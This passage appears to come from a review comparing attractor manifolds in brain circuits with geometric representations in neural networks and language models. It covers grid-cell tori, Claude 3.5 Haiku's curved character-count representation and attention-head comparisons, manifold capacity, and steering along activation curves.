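Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, derive the torus mathematically, without training a network on navigation. The order of movements on a plane doesn't affect where they end, and a code that path integrates must follow the same rule. Firing rates are also bounded, so the code's states cannot extend to infinity as the plane does. If the states form one connected, two-dimensional set without edges, that set must be a torus.

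A second argument starts from distances and assumes that the manifold is intrinsically flat, as a sheet of paper is even when rolled into a tube. It again assumes that the manifold is bounded and has no edges. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem, which links a surface's total curvature to its topology, then implies that the manifold is a torus or a Klein bottle. The Klein bottle is ruled out because it has no consistent left and right, which leaves the torus. For heading, which is one-dimensional, the corresponding shape is a ring.

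The argument for a torus depends heavily on the assumption that the manifold has no edges. An arena has walls, and a code for an arena can have edges too. Most of the networks in the 2022 study tracked position accurately without grid units, so the task did not require a toroidal code. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to codes that are effectively boundaryless.

Toroidal activity does not guarantee hexagonal fields either. Xu and colleagues built a feedforward network whose activity had to lie on a torus of adjustable size, and trained it to preserve small distances. The units had hexagonal fields only when the torus was of intermediate size. Smaller tori produced diffuse fields, and larger ones produced squarish fields.

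Periodic fields may also help with memory. When imperfect connections break a continuous attractor into separate resting points, noise can knock the state from one to the next. Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, point out that a place cell switches on once and off once as an animal crosses a track. With 4,096 neurons there are at most 8,192 switches, so if the track has 1,000 resting points, neighbouring points differ in about eight neurons. If each neuron has 16 fields, they differ in about 131, and noise is much less likely to move the state between them. In the group's simulations, 4,096 such neurons stored a position on a one-metre track to within millimetres, despite noisy neurons and faulty connections. The connections were set by a simple learning rule, so the simulations don't show whether training on a task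 would produce such a code.

What a network learns also depends on the period over which training scores its output. Brownell (2026), in *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks*, trained networks to hold one of ten digits as a bump of activity and then move to the next digit. When the score covered only a short period after the move, the networks learned to produce a brief pulse at the right place, which then faded. They learned to hold the new state only when the score ignored the first moments and covered a longer period. These are small networks from a single study, but the result suggests that accurate output is not enough to infer an attractor.

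### The same torus from a different mechanism

Even a trained network whose activity forms a torus may not work as a rat's brain does. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues found that the units that integrate movement in standard recurrent networks have band-like fields, and that the networks can path integrate without their grid units. Dorrell and Whittington describe a 2025 proposal by Tianhao Chu and colleagues that the network splits movement on a plane into movement along two directions and tracks each with its own ring attractor. In this account, the training objective then adds grid units that combine the bands.

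Two independent rings together form a torus, because a pair of angles, one from each ring, specifies a point on it. The shape test therefore cannot distinguish such a network from a two-dimensional attractor like Burak and Fiete's, in which the grid cells themselves perform the integration.

The evidence from animals favours the second design. The entorhinal cortex contains conjunctive cells, which have a grid pattern but fire only when the animal faces a particular direction. In attractor models, these cells push activity along the torus, as shifters push the bump around a ring. Vollan and colleagues estimated the connections between grid cells and conjunctive cells from the timing of their spikes, and found the offset that the models predict. In mice, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatially tuned cells also impaired path integration. No one has yet reported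 a network trained for position that uses conjunctive cells this way, although the 2019 network trained on heading developed the equivalent arrangement.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Recurrent networks also develop attractors when the variable isn't spatial. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks processed each review one word at a time and produced the classification at the end.

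The researchers searched for states that the network's update rule left almost unchanged, and these states lay close to a line. Positive words pushed the activity one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The position on the line was a running total of the evidence, which the output layer turned into a classification.

The evidence for the line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus came from a model fitted to a sample of neurons. Such a model can contain an attractor even when the circuit is a feedforward chain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided this risk by calculating the stable states from the trained network's connections.

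### A link to transformers

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2022), by James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens, connects this work to transformers. It starts from an earlier model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that learns to predict what an animal will sense after its next move. One part of the model tracks position from the animal's movements, and another stores what the animal sensed at each position and retrieves it when the animal returns.

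The retrieval step closely resembles attention, in which a transformer compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. The hippocampal model compares the current position with remembered positions and copies what the animal sensed at those that match.

Whittington and colleagues then changed a transformer so that a recurrent network updated its position signals with each movement. After training, units in the position signals had grid-like fields, and units that stored memories resembled place cells. Dorrell and Whittington note that Whittington's models were divided into modules from the start, so they are not evidence that training produces modules. The grid-like units also came from the recurrent component, which a standard transformer lacks.

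## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text

A standard transformer has no recurrent connections to carry a position from one moment to the next, but it has to track its position in some kinds of text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited length, and a model predicting such text has to output a newline when the next word would not fit. Gurnee and colleagues worked out in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, does this.

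The main example is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line ends with "atomic number 13, also called" and has 42 characters so far. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its leading space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the element is number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives only numbers that identify tokens, not their lengths or the line limit. It has to infer the limit from earlier lines, count the characters since the last newline, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

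To study this, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations, recovered the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, meaning it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A probe can score this well even if the model stores the count along a curve, as long as one coordinate rises steadily. On a spiral staircase, for example, height alone gives the number of the step, although most of the movement is around the staircase. The score therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count as a distance along one direction.

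The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinct while the activations stay similar in size. Representing the count with 150 perpendicular directions would take up too much of the residual stream. On a single straight line, neighbouring counts would either be too close together to tell apart or so widely spaced that the largest activations would be enormous.

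The curve describes averages, and the activations for individual tokens scatter around it. Probes trained to pick one of the 150 character counts had a typical error of five characters. The helix is weak evidence by itself, because principal component analysis produces waves from almost any data that changes smoothly, and changing the activations gives better evidence.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted the part of the activations that lay in the count's subspace, at a single early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In another, they changed the count that the model perceived at the end of the aluminum passage. If a is the activation and μ_c is the average activation for count c, they replaced a with

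a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

for the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Making the change within the six dimensions alone was enough to switch the model between breaking the line and continuing it. This passes the movement test, much as the laser did when it moved the fly's bump.

### Ten features and the place-cell comparison

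The researchers also looked for features using a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of them varied smoothly with the character count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. These features resemble the place cells of an animal on a straight track more closely in some properties than in others.

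The features most resemble place cells in how their ranges overlap. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between their centres, as the firing rates of two neighbouring place cells indicate an animal's position. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone closely reproduced the curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

The features for higher counts also cover wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues relate this to research on how animals and people perceive numbers, where larger quantities are harder to tell apart, rather than to research on place cells. A simpler explanation may be that the model adds up estimates of token lengths, so its errors probably grow along the line, as they do in path integration.

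The comparison is weakest in its units, place cells and features. A place cell exists whether or not anyone records it, whereas a feature is a direction that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learned while rebuilding the model's activations from a few directions at a time. That training might have divided up a curve that the model uses as a whole. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that an autoencoder can represent a curve either with a small fixed group of features that spans the whole subspace or with separate features that each cover one stretch. In artificial data with known shapes, the outcome depended on how many features the autoencoder could use at once. An intermediate number gave compact groups, and larger numbers gave many redundant, less specific features. Real language models showed a mixture.

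Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that their ten ranges are not arbitrary, because dictionaries of three different sizes learned similar ranges, including the widening. Some features split, and three covered roughly the same counts but responded to different line widths. Training rewarded sparsity in all three dictionaries, so their agreement does not rule out that the method affected the ranges.

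There is also no obvious population of neurons that could take the features' place. The model's most neuron-like units are in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. The attention heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLP layers did.

### Counting with attention heads

Each token enters the model as a vector, called its embedding, that already contains the token's length. Five attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into a count of the characters in the line so far. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the last newline. It then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens.

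One attention head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. Tokens average roughly four characters, so the head then contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. After that, it spreads its attention over as many as eight tokens. Once none of its attention reaches the newline, the line must be at least 12 tokens long, and the estimate rises to about 48 characters. The head also adjusts its estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

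Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch at different points, and their sum is a curve. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

### Rotating one curve against another

To detect the end of a line, attention heads compare the current count i with the line width k, which the model stores at the newline tokens on a second curve. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most where their dot product is largest.

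If the model stored the character count i and the line width k each along a single direction, their dot product would be proportional to i × k. That product is 2,100 for 42 characters in a line of 50 and 4,200 for 42 characters in a line of 100, so the attention head would respond more strongly to the line with more space left.

A circle works better. Suppose each count i sits at the angle ωi, each width k at ωk, and the head rotates one circle against the other by ωε. The dot product is then

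cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width. Let one turn of the circle cover 150 characters, so that ω is 2.4°, and let ε be 8. The dot product is 1 for 42 characters in a line of 50 and also for 92 in a line of 100, but −0.5 for 42 in a line of 100.

Haiku contains attention heads that use its six-dimensional curves to compare the character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean identical directions. After one of these heads applies its query and key weights, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the best match for each count is a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

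One such head is not enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses three heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and their combined output separates all the values. The features that respond to this output are active at particular distances from the end of the line. The researchers compare them to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

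Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat surface can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this surface ranked a randomly chosen position that needed a newline above one that did not 91% of the time.

The researchers used this account to construct an illusion. The symbols @@ mark positions in records of code changes, where some of the counting heads attend to them. When the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline. This disrupted the prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had moderate effects, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols.

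### Why the curve ripples

As the counts of two points on Haiku's curve move apart, the similarity between the points drops below zero, then rises above it again. The researchers call this ringing, after the ripples that appear in a signal when its high frequencies are removed.

They explain it with a simplified case in which the counts form a circle of 150 points. Ideally, each point would resemble only its close neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, which takes up to 150 dimensions. As in the eight-neuron ring, this pattern is a constant plus harmonics, each of which needs two dimensions. The best version in five dimensions keeps the constant and the first two harmonics. If the ideal similarity is a very narrow peak, two points separated by an angle x around the circle then have the similarity

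(1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x)/5.

| Difference in count | Angle x | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 30 | 72° | 0 |
| 44 | 106° | −0.25 |
| 75 | 180° | 0.2 |

The missing harmonics would have cancelled these ripples. In Haiku, Fourier components like these capture at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, even though they ignore the widening of the ranges. The researchers also produced a rippled curve without Fourier analysis, by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

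The harmonics also make the rotation possible. Turning the first harmonic by some angle, the second by twice that angle, and so on moves every point the same distance along the curve. This is a linear operation, so an attention head can perform it. Generally, no linear operation could slide an arbitrary curve in six dimensions along itself.

### Attempts to find the curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the main measurements on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters.

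| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.49 | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the formatting of the training text is the cause. The probe score is also an unreliable measure of how well a model predicts newlines. The two Pythia models have nearly the same score, but one predicts newlines far better than the other, and Gemma-3 predicts them well despite a low score.

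The curves in most of these models are simpler than Haiku's, with at least 94% of the variance in three dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve makes one turn in about 155 positions, close to the line width of 150. This match may be an artefact of principal component analysis, and repeating the measurement at other line widths would show whether it is. Features with hill-shaped tuning curves also appeared, and in Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2 their peaks covered nearly the whole line.

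Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added causal evidence from Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Deleting the three main dimensions of the curve sharply increased the model's errors in placing newlines, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. Training the model to move its activations closer to a perfect helix, without scoring its output, reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6, although it barely changed how well the activations fitted a helix (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73). When they copied only the helix part of the improved activations into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The curve is therefore necessary for good performance, but most of the improvement from ordinary training came from changes elsewhere in the activations.

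In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked how the curve formed in a small transformer trained on line breaks. The curve appeared suddenly, at the same time as accurate predictions. Deleting its subspace had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed.

Language models also compare two curves in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded over overlapping stretches of the sentence, and their combined output peaked just before the end. In another task, the model had to infer a length from earlier strings of random characters. The heads' keys and queries lay on similar rippled curves, and in two of the heads they matched best when the position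 equalled the expected length. The same heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study, but the model came from a different company.

### Other ordered quantities

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether such curves are common. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, row and column position in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers. As in the Haiku study, they averaged the activations for each value.

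| Quantity | Components that hold 90% of the variance | Best probe score on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation | 2–3, but 1 in Qwen's middle layers | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

The representation of a number's size did not form a clean curve. The average activations for different sizes did not lie in order, and none of the 20 features that varied most with size rose or fell steadily. A probe could still partly recover the size, so a successful probe does not imply that the representation has an orderly shape.

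Bassi and Tomar classify the representations of bracket depth and table columns as clean one-dimensional manifolds like Haiku's. But a single component explains over 90% of the variance in them, so they are nearly straight lines, whereas Haiku's curve bends through six dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, the average representations of bracket depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 was clearly different, so the main component may do little more than separate depth 0 from the rest. The depth probe was right on over 99% of its training examples but only about half of new ones.

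One proposed explanation is that a quantity gives a clean shape when the token's identity is enough to determine its value, and a more complicated shape when it requires information from several positions. This is doubtful for the examples offered with it, because an opening bracket looks the same at depth 1 and depth 5, and a table's column separator looks the same between any two columns.

Some attention heads in Qwen3-4B strongly rearranged the distances between indentation levels while keeping the levels in order, as Haiku's heads do with character counts. Qwen's heads rearranged number sizes almost as strongly but lost their order. The Gemma models rearranged both quantities much less strongly.

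Replacing the three main directions with those from a token with a different value ruined the probes' predictions in every task, while replacing random directions usually had almost no effect. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the replacement also changed the text the models generated.

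## Neuroscience methods applied to language models

Besides looking for curves, researchers have studied language models with methods developed for brain recordings, and they can compare each result with the model's answers. Some of these methods predict the answers much better than others.

### How many categories a population can separate

Vision researchers ask how easily a downstream neuron could tell one kind of object from another. A neural population's responses to a dog seen from many angles form one cloud of points, and its responses to a cat form another. A neuron that adds up its inputs with fixed weights can tell the two animals apart if a flat boundary separates the clouds.

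SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky quantified this idea as manifold capacity in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. Suppose that N neurons respond to P categories, each with its own manifold, and that each manifold is labeled plus or minus at random. In a large population, the chance that some flat boundary through the origin separates all the plus manifolds from all the minus manifolds drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P grows. The capacity is the ratio P/N at which this drop occurs.

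With two neurons and four categories, each a single point, a line through the origin can separate 8 of the 16 possible labellings. That is half, so the capacity is 4/2 = 2 categories per neuron. With three neurons and two categories, each an infinitely long straight line, a boundary that cuts neither line must be parallel to both, and only one plane through the origin is. That plane has the two lines either on the same side or on opposite sides, so it works for two of the four labellings. This is again half, but the capacity is only 2/3.

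If each manifold is flat and extends forever in D directions, the boundary must be parallel to all P × D of them. That leaves N − PD dimensions in which the manifolds behave like points, so half of the labellings succeed when P = 2(N − PD), or

P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

By this formula, 100 neurons can separate 200 points, 67 lines or about 10 ten-dimensional manifolds. Real manifolds are finite, so their capacity lies between the value for points and the value for infinite manifolds. It is higher when the manifolds are smaller and have fewer dimensions.

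A language model has far more dimensions than a test has categories, so researchers reduce the number of dimensions instead of adding categories. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes projecting the activity onto random subspaces to find the smallest number of dimensions in which the categories are separable at least half of the time. The capacity is the number of categories divided by this number of dimensions. If five categories need ten dimensions, the capacity is 0.5.

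Researchers first used capacity on artificial networks that recognise images and speech. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) extended it to language models and found that their capacity before training is close to the theoretical minimum, so any higher capacity comes from training. More recent papers track capacity while a network learns. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses changes in capacity to measure how far training reorganises a network's representations for a task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) applies the same theory to grokking, in which a network starts to handle new examples long after it has memorised its training data.

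### Separable categories and wrong answers

Capacity assumes the best possible readout. In the brain, the actual readout is usually unknown, but a language model's is a fixed matrix that turns the final activation vector into a score for each token. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared this readout with the best possible one. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences, each with a label for sentiment, topic and intent. Other language models then had to classify each sentence into one of five sentiments, given either an instruction or a few worked examples.

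The examples gave a higher capacity than the instruction did, but with five or fewer examples the models answered less accurately than with the instruction. Accuracy with five examples ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on which examples the researchers chose, and guessing would score 0.2. Capacity hardly differed between the best and worst runs. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that joyful sentences were labeled "Anger", the models failed to learn the new labels, although capacity stayed about as high as before.

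Capacity therefore predicts how well a newly trained classifier could do on these activations, but it doesn't predict the model's own answers. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the model's errors to a poor match between the activations and the readout matrix.

### How context moves words in different models

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* uses the idea of a category as a cloud of points to test whether different models arrange the same concepts in the same way, much as neuroscientists compare activity across monkeys. It does not compute capacity.

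The study put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others about things such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is the change in its activation from the neutral prompt to one of the others. For each model, the study tabulated the similarity between every pair of displacements. It could then compare two models' tables without matching the models' axes.

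The words moved in many directions, and the largest principal component explained only 7–15% of the variance. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations were modest, at most about 0.4 in size.

The study tested whether the pattern holds in other models by predicting how a word would move in a Llama, Ministral or Gemma model. It averaged the displacements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved like the target word in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions were better than those made with shuffled weights.

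Models whose displacements were more like those of Qwen2.5-32B, the best performer, tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (r = 0.78). This similarity correlated less strongly with model size (r = 0.31). However, stronger models may also have had better training data, which could make their geometry more alike. The measure also does not predict a model's answer to any particular question.

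### Abstract geometry from the hippocampus

Another neuroscience method tests whether a population represents one variable the same way regardless of the values of the others. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, took it from a study by Courellis and colleagues of recordings from the human hippocampus.

In the task, a person or model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers left or right, and learns whether the answer earned money. From time to time all the correct answers reverse without warning. Someone who has worked out that there are two hidden contexts can switch all four answers after one mistake, while someone who has memorised separate associations has to relearn each word. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial just after that first mistake was reliably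 above chance.

Two measures of geometry are cross-condition generalisation and the parallelism score. To measure cross-condition generalisation, researchers train a decoder to identify the context from some words and test it on others. When the context changes, the activity for each word moves in some direction. The parallelism score is the average cosine of the angle between these directions for different words.

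Suppose three neurons respond to "baf" with rates (0, 0, 0) in the first context and (0, 1, 0) in the second, and to "teq" with (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The changes between contexts are perpendicular for the two words, so the parallelism score is 0. A decoder trained on both words can identify the context perfectly by adding the second and third rates. A decoder trained only on "baf" uses the second neuron and is at chance on "teq". If the response to "teq" changed to (3, 1, 0) instead, the score would be 1 and the decoder trained only on "baf" would work for both words.

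| Measure of context (average over pairs of words) | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Cross-condition generalisation | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Llama and Qwen models had more abstract representations of context in sessions where they showed inference, especially in their higher layers. Word identity could be decoded almost perfectly in both kinds of session. Larger models showed inference more often and tended to have stronger context geometry, so part of the difference in the table may come from differences between models rather than between sessions of the same model.

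The models also differed from the brain in when they represented context. In the hippocampus, a clear representation of context before the stimulus was mostly limited to sessions with inference. In the language models, a decoder could identify the context with about 90% accuracy before the next word appeared, even in sessions without inference, probably because the text contained the whole history of answers and rewards.

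Zeng and Wang then trained the models in two ways. Ordinary training on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. Training the models only to make the movements between conditions parallel, and not to predict the text, raised the share to 43.2%. This second kind of training had little effect on accuracy when applied to the lower layers and the largest effect when applied to the higher ones.

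The second experiment is good evidence that the geometry affects behaviour. But computing the movements required sorting the trials by context, response and outcome. The training signal therefore contained information about the hidden contexts, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the parallel shape.

### Layers as time steps

Neuroscientists test for an attractor by perturbing a circuit's activity and tracking where it goes next. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics*, treating the model's layers as moments in time. They recorded the residual stream twice in each of the 32 layers, at the last token of 1,000 text samples, which gave 64 time steps per sample.

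Plots of each unit's value against its rate of change contained an average of 10.7 loops per unit, and almost none after the order of the steps was shuffled. These loops are weak evidence of special dynamics, because any value that rises and falls traces them. The plotted point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative.

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether the activity returns to its usual path after a push. They reduced the activity to two principal components, chose a grid of points in that plane, and replaced the model's activation with each point in turn. After pushes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activity moved back towards its usual path. After pushes at layer 0, it often ended up far away. Recovery was worst at layer 31, where almost no processing remains. In their abstract, they place the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which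 does not quite match these results.

The test is weaker than its counterparts in the fly and the mouse hypothalamus. Each replacement kept only two dimensions and set the others to their averages, so the pushes were far larger than natural variation. All of them were also made on the same sentence. Attention heads may also have restored the state by copying information from earlier tokens, much as relay cells return to their ring while the compass signal is on. The researchers did not report whether the pushes changed the model's next word, so the link between this self-correction and behaviour is unknown.

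### Comparing candidate shapes

Persistent homology found a loop in the activity of the mouse's head-direction system without any information about behaviour. Supervised multidimensional scaling instead starts from labels and a list of possible shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* to measure which shape best fits a language model's activations.

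Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For birthdays, the rules give these distances:

| Pair of dates | Line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters by season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a year apart | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Half a year apart | 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 January and 31 December | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For each rule, the method looks for a linear projection W of the activations x, here to three dimensions, that reproduces the distances d. It minimises

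Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

over all pairs. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on new examples. A good score means that the shape is visible from some linear viewpoint. The activations may still vary in many other ways.

Tiblias and colleagues gave models the birthdays of three people and a question. At the question's last token, the models' representations of the dates formed a circle when the question was who was born first, and clusters when it was who was born in summer. Lengths of time lay on a logarithmic line, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a month and a year. The researchers caution that this may come from their labels, which were also spaced logarithmically. City locations fitted a sphere better than a flat map.

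Competing shapes often scored so closely that the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to rank them. The method is also limited to the shapes on its list. The fit was poor when the labels were randomised, so the method doesn't find shapes in all data.

To test whether the models use the shapes, the group added noise to Llama-3.2-3B's first-layer activations at the last token of the date. Noise in two dimensions found by the method lowered accuracy as much as noise in much larger subspaces. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

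A clean shape does not guarantee good answers, though. In the task about who came first, guessing among the three names would give 33%:

| Model | Fit to a circle (higher is better) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.27 | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.97 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.91 | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.50 | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.48 | 39% |

The model with the best circular fit had the lowest accuracy, and two Llama models with nearly the same fit differed by 42 percentage points in accuracy. Across all tasks, fit correlated with accuracy (Spearman's ρ = 0.51), but only in the three Llama models that did better than chance.

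### Steering along a curve

Researchers used a laser to move the activity in the fly from one heading to another. The closest equivalent in a language model is steering, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes the output. Monkeys with a brain-computer interface could rarely produce off-manifold activity within a day, but a researcher can write any activation into a model. Steering usually adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. On the eight-neuron ring, a straight line from 0° to 180° passes through the centre, where every neuron fires at 10 and the activity represents no heading.

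*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths through the activation space of Llama-3.2-1B. After the model read about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

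They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 towards 700 without changing the width of its predicted distribution. Along the straight line, the distribution became much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Along the curve, the width stayed close to its original value as the mean changed.

They also trained probes at each layer to tell nine means apart, to study the directions from which a probe can read the mean. A probe that separated 300 from 350 worked only for nearby values, as expected when values lie along a curve. The probes' weight vectors spread over more dimensions with each layer until the last, where they spread over fewer.

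An independent reproduction published in May 2026 found the same curves and the same difference between the two kinds of steering. But even with Sarfati and colleagues' code, it could not match the accuracy they reported for constructing probes for intermediate means from the probes for neighbouring means. The drop in dimensions at the last layer also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the probes' weights during training. The drop appeared with the original optimizer, AdamW, but not with L-BFGS, which comes closer to the exact best fit and produced weight vectors that occupied few dimensions at every layer. The language model was the same in both cases, so the drop results at least partly from how the researchers fitted the probes.

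Wurgaft and colleagues tested steering with days, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer and another through the model's average output probabilities. They then compared distances between answers in the two spaces:

| Task | Correlation of output distances with distances along the activation curve | With straight-line activation distances |
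|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations in the middle column are high partly because distances along any two curves are nearly proportional if both pass through the same items in the same order with fairly even spacing. The steering experiments are better evidence. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday changed the most likely answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along straight lines made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any day. When the researchers searched for activations that would make the output change naturally, the search led back to the curve.

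Goodfire describes the same effect in a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced garbled images or made the car jump. Drawing a curve this way requires labelled examples. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the activations, to learn the curved geometry without labels.

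Steering along a curve changes the output smoothly in some experiments and abruptly in others. Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes when they replaced activations at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains before the answer. Gupta and colleagues steered the same model around its ring of weekdays from an early layer and saw abrupt switches. The layers in between may explain the difference, since they could turn a smooth change in the activation into a choice among seven days.

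## Where transformers differ from the brain circuits

Llama's abrupt switches between weekdays suggest that a ring in a language model need not behave like the ring in a fly's compass. Transformers and brain circuits also differ in how they store a state, how their manifolds get their shapes and what else they represent in the same space. Each difference affects how we can interpret a curve in a transformer.

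### Memory without recurrence

A ring attractor maintains its bump of activity through a loop of connections, so any error in the bump's position also persists. If each second adds an independent error of 5°, the typical error after 100 seconds is 50°, because the typical total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number.

A transformer has no such internal loop. The residual stream at each token starts from that token's embedding, and attention adds information about earlier text by reading vectors the model computed at earlier tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku's first layer estimates the character count afresh at every token, so a wrong estimate at one token does not carry over to the first-layer estimate at the next.

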